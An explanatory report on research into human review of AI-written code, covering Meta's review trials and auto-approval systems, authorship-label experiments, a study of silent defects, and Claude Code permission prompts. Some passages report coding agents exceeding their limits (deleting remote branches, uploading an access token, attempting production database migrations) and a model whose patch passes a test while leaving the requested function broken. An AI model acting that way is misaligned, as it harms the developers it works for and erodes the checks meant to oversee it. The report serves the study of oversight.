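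### What Meta meant by "safe"

Maddila and colleagues call the two experiments safety trials, compare them to trials of new medicines, and describe the collapsed design as a "safe user experience". Unlike drug safety trials, which measure harm to patients, Meta's trials measured delay. They didn't count defects, so the results don't show whether reviewers wasted the 6.7% extra time or used it to catch bad patches.

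Meta has a good case that reviewers wasted much of the time they spent on AI patches. When reviewers could see the patches, authors applied about one in five of those shown, so reviewers who vetted every patch spent most of that effort on code that was never applied. Letting the author choose first saves reviewers time. Once an author applies a patch, it becomes part of a new version of the diff, which the reviewer can read like any other code. The validators have normally run by then, and reviewers can still expand the patch at any time.

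Maddila and colleagues also argue that checking a fix to the author's code adds to the load of experienced reviewers, who are already overloaded, so the researchers put that job "back on authors".

However, the validators are a weaker safeguard than they look. People often write review comments about things the automatic checks missed, and a patch can pass those same checks without doing what the comment asked. In the dictionary example, a patch that set the value whether or not the key was there would compile, and it would pass the tests unless one of them covered a key that already had a value. The person most likely to notice the defect is the reviewer who asked for the key to be checked.

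Code authors see the patch directly below a reviewer's comment, and some may assume it is what the reviewer had in mind. With the patch collapsed, the reviewer may never have looked at it. The reviewer might catch the mistake in the new version of the diff, but none of Meta's measures track how often reviewers go back and read an applied patch.

The steady acceptance rate also doesn't show whether more of the applied patches were defective in the second trial. To find out, Meta could randomly assign diffs to have their patches visible or collapsed, then count reverts (when someone undoes a change), production incidents, and later repairs to the patched lines. Many defects never cause an incident, so experts should also inspect a sample of the applied patches without knowing which group each came from.

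This would take a bigger trial than the ones Meta ran to measure time. If 4% of applied patches later needed repair when they were collapsed for reviewers, and 3% when they were visible, Meta would need about 5,300 applied patches in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At LargeLSFT's acceptance rate, each group would need about 27,000 actionable comments. MetaMateCR was handling thousands of comments a week, so the trial would probably last a few months.

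A quicker, rougher check would be for experts to inspect the patches that reviewers disapproved of in the first trial. If nearly all were harmless, or were patches that no author would have applied anyway, the vetting added little.

### Meta's later work on review

A later trial at Meta aimed to increase scrutiny. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, July 2026) reported on 15,794 diffs that a model had rated among the riskiest 5%. Meta assigned an additional reviewer to a random half of them. If the author tried to merge the diff without approval from that reviewer or another recommended one, a warning appeared, which the author could bypass by giving a reason.

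The share of diffs that ended below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, and authors abandoned 13% more diffs. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments and spent about 1% longer looking at the code, while the time from publication to merging grew by only 0.45%.

Three of the researchers, Rui Abreu, Nachiappan Nagappan and Peter Rigby, had also worked on the MetaMateCR paper, where longer viewing time was a reason to withdraw a feature. Paraspatki and colleagues instead count it among the signs of a more thorough review. Both views are reasonable, since a risky diff deserves more attention than a routine patch, but viewing time doesn't show whether the extra attention found any defects. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't directly capture defect prevention. The fall in risk is also a fall in a model's score, and a code author who has been warned about the score has a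 reason to rework the code until it drops.

Meta has been removing human reviewers from some decisions. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that each developer now produces 51% more diffs per month than a year earlier, with coding agents responsible for over 80% of the increase, and that the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours is falling. Meta's system, RADAR, combines fixed rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer to pick out low-risk diffs, and it can merge some of them without a person reading them. When it approves a diff written by an AI or another automated tool, it waits for a set delay, then merges the diff unless a person has rejected it.

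RADAR had merged more than 331,000 diffs by the time of the paper. People reverted the diffs it reviewed a third as often as other diffs, and those diffs caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. Experts also examined the incidents by hand, and a terse footnote appears to mean that human review would not have caught any of them. RADAR selects low-risk diffs, which should cause less trouble whoever reviews them, so the comparison can't show that human review is unnecessary. But it does show that Meta can trace reverts and incidents to individual diffs, which a trial of MetaMateCR's effect on defects would require.

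Hiding patches from reviewers also depends on having a human author to check them, and many of Meta's diffs no longer have one. An agent called RACER writes diffs for routine jobs such as removing unused code, and revises them when developers comment. Adams and colleagues report that about 3,000 of its diffs are merged each week, 59% of them without human revisions. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports that another Meta agent, which repairs failing tests, published nearly 1,600 diffs in three months, and that engineers accepted and merged 25.5% of them. A reviewer may be the first person to read the code in diffs like these, so a design that relies on the author to check patches would be relying on the agent.

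Automatic approval has since spread to PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project that began at Meta. PyTorch (2026) announced in May that it would build its own version of RADAR, called GreenLight. It planned to limit automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files in question, because the method relies on trusting the author. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the system was in use by November. When GreenLight approves a maintainer's pull request, that maintainer may be the only person who has read the code.

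## Experiments on one-click suggestions and AI authorship labels

Bloomberg and Meta both looked at where a fix appears and who sees it. Neither varied how hard the code was to read, or whether the screen credited the fix to a person or to an AI. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) varied both in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, an experiment with 385 participants that appeared at FSE, a software engineering conference, in July 2026. (Provenance means where the code came from.)

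Each participant reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision, a small edit made in response to a reviewer's comment. The revision appeared inline, like the suggested changes B-Assist posts on GitHub, and the participant accepted or rejected it with a single action. Some participants got simple code and others complex code. A label credited the revision to a person or to an AI, and the revision was either correct or incorrect.

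Because the researchers knew which revisions were correct, they could count false acceptances and false rejections, which they call "over-compliance" and "under-compliance".

Participants made more false acceptances when the code was complex (p < .05). The authorship label had no statistically significant effect on their decisions, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

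An experiment of this size could still have missed a fairly large effect of the label. Only people who saw an incorrect revision could falsely accept one. If the groups were equal, that was about 192 people, with 96 for each label. Suppose about half of them accepted the incorrect revision. Then

standard error of the difference ≈ √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 96) ≈ 7.2 percentage points

smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection ≈ 2.8 × 7.2 ≈ 20 percentage points

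The AI label could have raised or lowered false acceptance by 10 points, and the experiment would probably have missed it. Complexity probably had a sizeable effect, because with groups this small, a difference between them must reach about 14 points to be significant.

Singh and colleagues had predicted the result for complexity. They reasoned that complex code increases reviewers' mental load and uncertainty, which makes them rely more on shortcuts and on any existing suggestion. It's also possible that reviewers tried just as hard and the errors were harder to see. An interface that slows reviewers down might reduce their use of shortcuts, but reviewers who still can't see an error after reading carefully need something else, such as a test that exposes it.

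The experiment can't show whether one-click acceptance makes people careless, because every participant had the same one-click button. To find out, researchers would have to give a second group the same revisions and make them type each accepted edit into the code themselves. That group would see more of the surrounding code as well as doing more work, so separating the two effects might require a third group that opens the file and then presses a button. The result for complexity suggests running this test on complex code first, because accepting a revision always takes one click but checking it takes much longer when the code is complex.

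### Microsoft's test of AI disclosure

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of label, which credits a human author and adds that the author used AI. Between 13 October and 10 November 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four code snippets (1,788 reviews in total). Three snippets came from earlier research and contained two or four planted bugs each. The fourth, a noughts-and-crosses game that an AI had written, had no planted bugs.

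The snippets appeared under the names of four invented engineers. Reese and Skylar had the title Level 1 Engineer, the lowest in the study, while Leslie and Pat were Principal Engineers. At each level, one engineer's commit message (the author's note on the change) ended with "AI was used to assist with code generation" and the other's ended with "No AI was used in generating the code." The researchers paired the code with the engineers at random, so differences between the snippets would average out.

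After each review, participants rated the code's quality, readability and security. They also rated the author's competence and laziness, and how likely they were to recommend the author for a job. The researchers counted the comments participants left on the code, but didn't ask anyone to approve or reject it.

Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on any of these measures. For competence, Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, was −0.07. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. On the researchers' own combined score for competence, the estimate was −0.034, with a 95% interval from −0.130 to +0.061.

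The code author's job title did affect the ratings. The same code got lower marks for quality, readability and security when it came from a Level 1 engineer, and the author scored 0.178 lower for competence. Senior participants marked junior authors down about as much as junior participants did. But the title did not affect the number of comments or the hiring recommendation.

The screen gave the two labels very different prominence, so the results don't show that reviewers care about seniority and not about AI. The author's title was in a header that stayed in view, next to a name and a photo. The AI disclosure was a single sentence in the commit message, with no icon or badge. Participants also had to give the author's level in the first question after each review, just before they rated the code, and no question was about AI.

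Even the question about the author's level didn't work as an attention check. Only 48.1% of answers matched the title on the screen. Butler and colleagues think many participants thought they were being asked to guess the level from the code, as one developer had in a pilot. The study had no equivalent check for AI disclosure. The best evidence that anyone noticed the disclosure is the optional written feedback, where participants mentioned AI in 28 of 238 responses about AI-labelled code and 7 of 236 responses about other code.

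### Studies in which the label had an effect

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, had 37 computer science students review 60 small pull requests while lying in a brain scanner. Each pull request came with a photo of a man, a photo of a woman or a computer avatar as its supposed author. The researchers changed the author label on every pull request in a second version of the test, so they could compare responses to the same code. Students had 25 seconds to read each pull request and press a button to accept or reject it.

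Participants in a study by Huang and colleagues accepted 78.03% of the pull requests with a machine label, 79.68% of those with a man's photo and 84.36% of those with a woman's. The difference among the three rates was statistically significant but small. The researchers concluded that people were less likely to accept code from machines, and Butler and colleagues cite the study for that finding.

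These results are weaker evidence of a bias against machines than they first appear. The significance test compared all three labels at once, and the woman's label differed most from the others. If the 1,722 decisions in the test were split evenly among the labels, the 1.65-point gap between machines and men had a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it could easily be noise. Comparing machines with men and women combined gives a gap of 4 points and a p-value just above .05. These figures are rough because they assume the decisions were independent, although each student made dozens of them.

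*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that found a clearer effect, on ratings of the author. The researchers showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code and told them another engineer had written it, either with or without AI assistance. Reviewers who thought the engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

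Butler and colleagues give more detail from a fuller paper by Gai and two of the same co-authors. The experiment took place at a large Chinese technology company, and the overall effect was *d* = −0.31. The effect was *d* = −0.46 among reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves and close to zero (*d* = −0.02) among those who had.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java projects containing faulty code that Copilot had written. They told 14 participants where the code came from. The other 14 were not told and often failed to work it out. The informed group searched more, used Copilot more often, and did better at finding and repairing the faults, but also reported a heavier mental workload.

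These results are encouraging, but every part of the code that participants had to check contained a bug, so extra suspicion could only help them. If some of the code had been correct, some of the informed group might also have rewritten parts that already worked, and this experiment could not measure that mistake.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. The researchers chose code from before October 2021 to make sure that people had written it, then planted faults in it. They labelled some passages as the work of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one.

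Participants spent longer looking at the labelled passages. The label added about 5 seconds to the 15 people spent on one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a more complex 25-line passage. It made little difference for very short passages. One game developer said that oddly complex code from a person probably had a reason behind it, whereas the same code from an AI immediately looked strange.

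But the participants did not read more closely. People's eyes make shorter jumps when they read code line by line, and the jumps were about the same length with and without the label. The researchers didn't measure how many planted faults people found, so it isn't known whether the extra time was useful. Participants may have spent some of it reading the label, which included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some of them went back and forth between it and the code to check that the tool had done what it was asked.

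*Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, by Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), found that the stated source of a patch changed how people reviewed it. According to Khojah and colleagues, reviewers in that study looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a machine had written the patch.

| Study | Participants | What the AI label described | Outcome | Effect of the AI label |
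|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | A revision by an AI | Correct and incorrect decisions to accept or reject | None supported |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 Microsoft engineers | A person who used AI | Ratings and number of comments | None detected |
| Huang and colleagues | 37 students | An automated repair tool | Decisions to accept or reject | Slightly fewer acceptances, possibly noise |
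| Acar and colleagues | 1,026 engineers | A person who used AI | Rating of the author's competence | 9% lower |
| Tang and colleagues | 28 people, mostly students | Code by Copilot | Repair of faulty code | More searching, better repairs |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | Code by a fictional AI tool | Eye movements | Longer viewing, no closer reading |

### Why the results differ

Butler and colleagues think the penalty was absent at Microsoft mainly because its engineers are used to AI. In their sample, 97.8% used it to write code at least occasionally, whereas only 41% at the Chinese company had adopted it. According to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025), the Chinese company's adoption data came from January to December 2024, about a year before the Microsoft experiment.

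The numbers fit this explanation well. Weighting the Chinese company's two groups by their size gives

(0.59 × −0.46) + (0.41 × −0.02) ≈ −0.28

which is close to the −0.31 that the researchers found overall. If Microsoft's engineers reacted in the same way, and only the 2.2% who never used AI counted as non-adopters, the expected effect would be

(0.022 × −0.46) + (0.978 × −0.02) ≈ −0.03

Someone who uses AI "occasionally" may not have adopted it. Moving those engineers, another 18.1%, into the non-adopter group changes the prediction to about −0.11. Microsoft's result of −0.07 is between the two predictions.

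This doesn't prove that using AI makes people more tolerant of it, because the engineers at the Chinese company chose whether to adopt the tool, and those who did may have thought well of AI from the start. AI tools also improved between the two experiments, so reviewers in late 2025 had more reason to expect that a colleague's AI-assisted code would work. Butler and colleagues also discuss 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, mostly outside programming, in which people trusted others less for disclosing AI use. The loss of trust was smaller among people who viewed technology favourably, but it did not disappear.

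Another possibility is that many of Microsoft's participants missed the disclosure. People who missed it couldn't react to it, so the measured effect would be the true effect multiplied by the share who noticed. On Microsoft's scale, the Chinese company's penalty would be about −0.28, and the lower end of Microsoft's interval is −0.130. A penalty that large could fit inside the interval only if fewer than about 46% of participants noticed the disclosure (0.130 ÷ 0.28). That's possible, given how the screen presented it, but the commit message was only a few sentences long.

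Butler and colleagues also suggest that reviewers treat an AI working alone differently from a person using AI as a tool, which is plausible but explains little of the disagreement. The supposed author in Huang's study was a machine, with nobody responsible for the code, while the author at Microsoft was an engineer who could answer for it. But Acar and colleagues also described an engineer who had used AI, and still found a penalty. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, the pattern was reversed, and people trusted a person who disclosed AI use less than an AI that did the same job alone. The difference in Huang's study was also so small that there may be nothing to explain.

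What the studies measured explains more of the pattern. The label had its clearest effects on how people rated an author, how long they looked at code and how hard they searched for faults. Its effect was small or undetectable in the two experiments that asked people to accept or reject code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 64.9% reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests, but a reviewer can distrust the author and still accept an edit that looks right. Similarly, the junior title at Microsoft lowered ratings but did not change the number of comments.

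### What to expect from a label

Reviewers often can't work out from the code whether AI wrote it, as the uninformed half of Tang's participants showed. An authorship label gives them that information and can make them look for longer, but it doesn't identify which line is wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about Tang's experiment, in which the label prompted people to search but they still had to do the checking themselves.

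If a label only makes people more suspicious in general, it does more harm to good code than to bad. Take the 1,000 changes from the start of this report, of which reviewers using interface A accepted 855 good ones and 45 defective ones. Suppose an AI label makes them reject another 5% of the changes they would have accepted, whatever the quality:

| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
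| Good changes accepted | 855 | 812 |
| Defective changes accepted | 45 | 43 |
| Defective share of accepted changes | 5% | 5% |

The label leads the team to reject about two defective changes and 43 good ones that it would otherwise have accepted. For the label to be worthwhile, an average defect would have to do about 19 times as much damage as losing a good change. That may be true of code that handles payments, but probably not of a formatting fix.

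An AI authorship label helps more if the suspicion it raises leads to checks that can separate good code from bad. Tang's participants searched code they were allowed to edit, with up to 20 minutes for each project. A reviewer looking at an inline suggestion has fewer ways to check it. Khojah's participants had no tests to run, and the label held their attention for longer but didn't change how closely they read.

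A label also doesn't distinguish one AI-written change from another. On a team where an agent writes nearly every change, nearly all of them have the same label, and reviewers will probably stop noticing it, as browser users seem to do with common warnings. Code complexity does vary between changes, and Singh and colleagues found that it affects false acceptances. They recommend that review tools point out complex code and encourage reviewers to consider suggestions there more carefully. Their experiment supports focusing on complex code, but they didn't test whether such a notice would work. A team could also make complex suggestions easier to judge by splitting them up, though a reviewer could then accept half of a repair, as could happen with B-Assist.

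Many review tools already show job titles, and Butler and colleagues argue that designers should ask which facts about an author a tool needs to display. Their results give a team a good reason to hide the title during review, because showing it lowered the ratings of identical code. The case for hiding AI use is weaker at a company like Microsoft, and stronger where many reviewers don't use AI and might mark down a colleague for admitting to it.

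Labels are also useful after a merge. If the repository keeps a record of who or what wrote each change, a team can compare how often people later revert or repair AI-written code and human-written code of similar difficulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that when a label disappears during an ordinary merge, the history is incomplete but looks complete. Claude Code and some other agents now add a standard "Co-Authored-By" line to commit messages by default, which survives unless someone removes it when combining the commits.

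## A laboratory study of defects that pass the automatic checks

Many reviewers rely on automatic checks to judge whether a change works, which an authorship label can't show, but silent defects pass these checks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted silent defects in a coding agent's work and recorded how 36 people responded.

All the participants could program in Python, and most rated themselves intermediate. They wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that measured their heart rate. Neither device reliably showed whether someone had found a defect, so the useful results come from the participants' actions, their finished code and their own ratings.

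### The interface and the three conditions

The screen had a task brief, a code editor, a chat with the agent, and an area where participants could run the code on their own inputs. There was no accept button, because the agent edited the file directly. To finish a task, participants had to use the agent, and the code had to pass a set of pre-merge checks. They couldn't see what the checks tested. According to the instructions, the checks covered only basic functionality, and passing them didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

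Each person completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. Every round had one task in each condition, in an order that varied between participants:

- **No defect:** the agent wrote correct code, which passed the checks.
- **Silent defect:** the code broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks.
- **Visible failure:** the code failed the checks, and a comment with the result pointed out the problem.

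After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done. One person never started their last silent-defect task, which left 71 to analyse.

### The billing task

In one task, the agent had to write a function that worked out each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. A refund should reduce the total, and a cancelled charge should have no effect. In the silent-defect version, the agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. Some invented amounts show why this was easy to miss:

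| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| A charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $30 | $50 | $50 |
| A charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Only the refund test exposes the error. The faulty code passed the checks, so none of them can have compared a total that a refund should have reduced. A participant could also find the mistake by reading the code, and nine of the 12 people who got this version fixed it. The other five defects were harder:

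| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed status, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Leaves out members' later classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
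| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| **All six** | | **28 of 71** | **4.13** |

The overall rate of 39% is therefore a poor guide to how often people miss silent defects in general. It would have been near 75% if all six defects had been like the billing one, and near 8% if all six had been like the timetable one, where the code had `<=` instead of `<`.

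Agents also produce silent defects that researchers didn't plant. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes one from Django, a Python web framework. The task was to provide a `flush()` command that would send any waiting output immediately. A small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, left `flush()` broken and made the program flush after every write instead. The official test wrote text, called `flush()`, wrote more text, and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. The writes had caused one, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after a write and then called `flush()`, no flush happened. The patch also crashed on outputs that supported writing but not flushing, which had worked before.

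### Where people went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues traced each silent-defect task through the participant's messages, test runs and edits to find where the attempt ended:

| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The participant checked in a general way | 23 |
| The participant tested a real risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
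| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| The participant resolved the defect | 28 |

Few people stopped checking just because the automatic checks had passed. The most common failure was relying on a general check, such as rerunning the example from the brief or asking the agent to check its own code. In the billing task, rerunning the example might not have involved a refund. Someone who tested a cancelled charge would have been checking a real requirement, but the faulty code would still have given the right total. The participants who misread their evidence had a wrong result on the screen but didn't see what it meant.

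One successful participant noticed that the example for the tags task never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters. They tried mixing them, and the code failed. This took little programming skill, but they had to compare the brief with the evidence they already had and look for what was missing.

Asking an AI to check the code is a poor substitute. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten recent models judge finished code, half of which was wrong. The models were right 53% of the time. The lenient ones accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Asking the agent to write tests carries a similar risk, because the tests can expect a buggy result, as Microsoft's did. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) calls such tests "misguided". An example would be a billing test that expects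 a total of $50 after a full refund.

Of the 43 failures, 34 ended before the participant had any evidence that could have exposed the defect. In the 35 tasks where participants did produce such evidence, they resolved 26 of the defects, or 74%. An interface that showed everyone the right test result might therefore raise the overall resolution rate well above 39%. The rate probably wouldn't reach 74%, because the people who came up with the right test were likely to be better programmers. Beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

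Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They did extra checking about equally often in both rounds, on 92% of tasks in the first and 91% in the second. But in the second round they chose better checks and were better at interpreting the results. In the first round, their checks produced evidence of the defect in 15 tasks, and they recognised the defect in 11 of those. In the second, their checks produced such evidence in 20 tasks, and they recognised the defect in 19.

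Everyone got feedback on their past decisions, so the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of practice. This weakens what looks like a strong case for giving reviewers such feedback. The feedback may also have taught people about the experiment. One participant, who had felt sure of all three tasks but failed one, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". A working programmer who learned of a single missed bug would have less reason to expect another in the next few changes.

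### Confidence, thoroughness and time

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had left a silent defect in the code. Average confidence was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. People found more defects in the second round, but their confidence was still a poor guide to whether they had found one.

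Everyone had to get a pass before finishing, so the pass may have kept confidence high. But *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in an experiment without that requirement. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers saw short functions, each with an AI-written assertion (a line of code that states what must be true of the result). They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have achieved by guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. Plain-English explanations didn't help overall, and poor ones made people more confident than having no explanation.

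Participants in the agent study also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were a better guide to whether they had resolved a defect than their confidence was. The average rating was 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, for the one they resolved. The ratings were of little use for comparing one person with another, since some people gave high ratings to everything.

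Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. The extra time may have gone into work that follows finding a defect. A participant who finds one has to correct the code or ask the agent to do it, test the new version and run the required checks again, while someone who misses it can move straight on. If that work took five minutes, participants would have spent the same time looking in both cases. The difference therefore doesn't show that taking longer helps people find defects, or that an interface should slow them down.

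Time and success remained strongly linked after the researchers adjusted for round and task order, but that adjustment can't show which caused which. The differences between tasks also count against a simple rule that more time means better detection. The billing task was the quickest on average, at 6.1 minutes, and had the most resolved defects, while the timetable task took 8.7 minutes and had the fewest.

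Participants were also not typing for 62% of the time on resolved tasks and 43% on missed ones. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that they may have been reading and thinking. Some may have been waiting for the agent to make a correction, in which case the pause would again be a result of finding the defect. Researchers could test whether extra time helps people find defects by making a random half of participants wait a few minutes before they can finish a task, then comparing how many defects each half finds.

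### After a visible failure

Several people said in interviews that an obvious error had made them more suspicious of the agent afterwards. The results only weakly support this. Participants resolved 38.9% of silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40% of those that came after it.

The timing seemed to matter more. When the silent defect came right after the visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a correct task came in between, they resolved it in one of 11 (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more careful for a short time, and that one success was enough to undo this.

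The 9.1% detection rate comes from 11 tasks by six people, and it is too low to fit well with the explanation that extra care wore off, which should have returned detection to about 39%, the rate before the visible failure. The silent defects in those tasks always came last in a round, so tiredness may have contributed, and a few weak programmers among the six could have had a large effect. The published figures also disagree slightly, since 12 and one add up to 13 out of 35, which is 37%, not 40%. Six tasks are also too few to show what happens over the long series of permission prompts that an agent like Claude Code can produce.

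### A passing check beside an accept button

Many approval screens show a green mark close to the button that accepts the change. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that this could encourage false acceptances, but that is an inference. Every participant had the checks, so the study could not measure how many defects people would find without them. The setup also differed from a screen with an accept button because the checks had to pass before participants could finish, much like GitHub's required checks.

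The best direct evidence comes from the interviews. One participant ran the test cases and the pre-merge check and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports the same habit in everyday work. Several of the 17 developers interviewed relied on test results instead of reading an agent's code.

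Hiding the mark would be a mistake, because a pass is useful information. Take the 1,000 changes from the start of this report, 100 of them defective, and suppose that the checks catch half of the defects and wrongly fail no good changes. Then

share of passing changes that are defective = 50 ÷ (900 + 50) ≈ 5.3%

A pass nearly halves the chance that a change is defective, from 10% to 5.3%. Running the same checks again can't reduce it further, because the 50 remaining defects are ones these checks can't find. In the experiment, however, half of the agent's first versions that passed were defective, because the first version passed in both the no-defect and the silent-defect conditions, which were equally common.

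The value of a pass also depends on who wrote the tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which 50 of 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (21.8%) passed AI-written tests but failed tests the model had not seen. After the model used the AI-written tests to revise its patches, more patches passed, but the share of passing patches that failed the unseen tests rose to 25.5%. Newer agents make fewer mistakes but still rely too much on their own tests. Cuadron and Gupta found that recent agents completed 95% of requests correctly when they handled one request at a time. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, although those tests barely reduced the chance of an error. A statement in an agent's summary that all tests passed is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on tests the team wrote beforehand.

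Experienced reviewers can reject code even when they know it has passed automatic checks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written patches from 2024 and 2025, and told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. They would have refused to merge about half, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human-written code. Some objections were about style, but others were that the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The maintainers knew these projects well, and METR offered them a bonus for good reviews, while the participants in the agent study were new to their tasks.

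Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools show what a pass establishes and which requirements are untested. For the billing task, the screen might list charges and cancellations as tested and refunds as untested. People may also find specific tests easier to work with. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), participants reported less mental effort when an assistant gave them tests to help them judge its code.

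The list would have to be accurate, and a tool couldn't build it from coverage, the usual measure of which code the tests ran. *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) explains that a test can run code without being able to detect a wrong result. For example, a billing test might process a refund and check only that the program didn't crash. A list based on coverage would then show refunds as tested, which could be worse than a plain green mark.

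An experiment could compare a screen with no test result, one with a plain pass, and one with a pass and a list of untested requirements. It would also need many correct changes, to count how many of them the list led people to reject. If the list raised people's detection of silent defects from 39% to 55%, researchers would need about 150 silent-defect tasks in each group for an 80% chance of finding the difference. At two such tasks per person, each group would need at least 75 people, about twice as many as took part in the whole study.

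## Claude Code: repeated permission prompts and what replaced them

Participants in the silent-defect study each made six decisions, all about finished code. Claude Code originally showed a permission prompt for each shell command or file edit, so a developer could face dozens or even hundreds of decisions a day.

Permission requests can prevent harm that code review would never find. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists incidents from the company's log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live production database. None of these effects would have appeared in a diff, but a person who read the commands first could have stopped them.

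### What the approval rates can show

In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure for August as 97% and reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. That is 13 times the 3% rejection rate for prompts about single actions.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The lower approval rate for plans makes the reflex explanation more believable, since users who simply agreed to everything would approve plans too. A plan is written in ordinary language and arrives while the developer is thinking about the task as a whole.

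But the two requests also call for different decisions. A developer can dislike a safe plan over matters of preference, such as which library to use or how much old code to rewrite, but has little to disagree with in a command that runs the tests. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the plan prompt's third option is "No, keep planning", after which the developer tells Claude what to change. So some of the 39% may have come from people who liked most of the plan. Many had also asked for a plan, so they were ready to read one.

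The 97% acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether users are careful, since careful and careless users can accept at the same rate. Researchers could separate the effect of format from the effect of content by presenting the same harmful step to some developers as one line of a plan and to others as a separate prompt.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Claude may have made fewer bad requests as the models improved, or users may have become less attentive. The group of people answering prompts had also changed, because some users could switch to automatic review starting in March.

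### How users avoided the prompts

Many users had found ways to stop the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which lets Claude Code run matching commands without asking. Few of these rules seem to have been narrow. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which runs other programs. It considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent because a Python script can also delete files or send data anywhere. If both percentages refer to all active users, about 1.5% had only narrow rules.

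The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had used the bypass setting, which turns off nearly all prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the bypass setting on.

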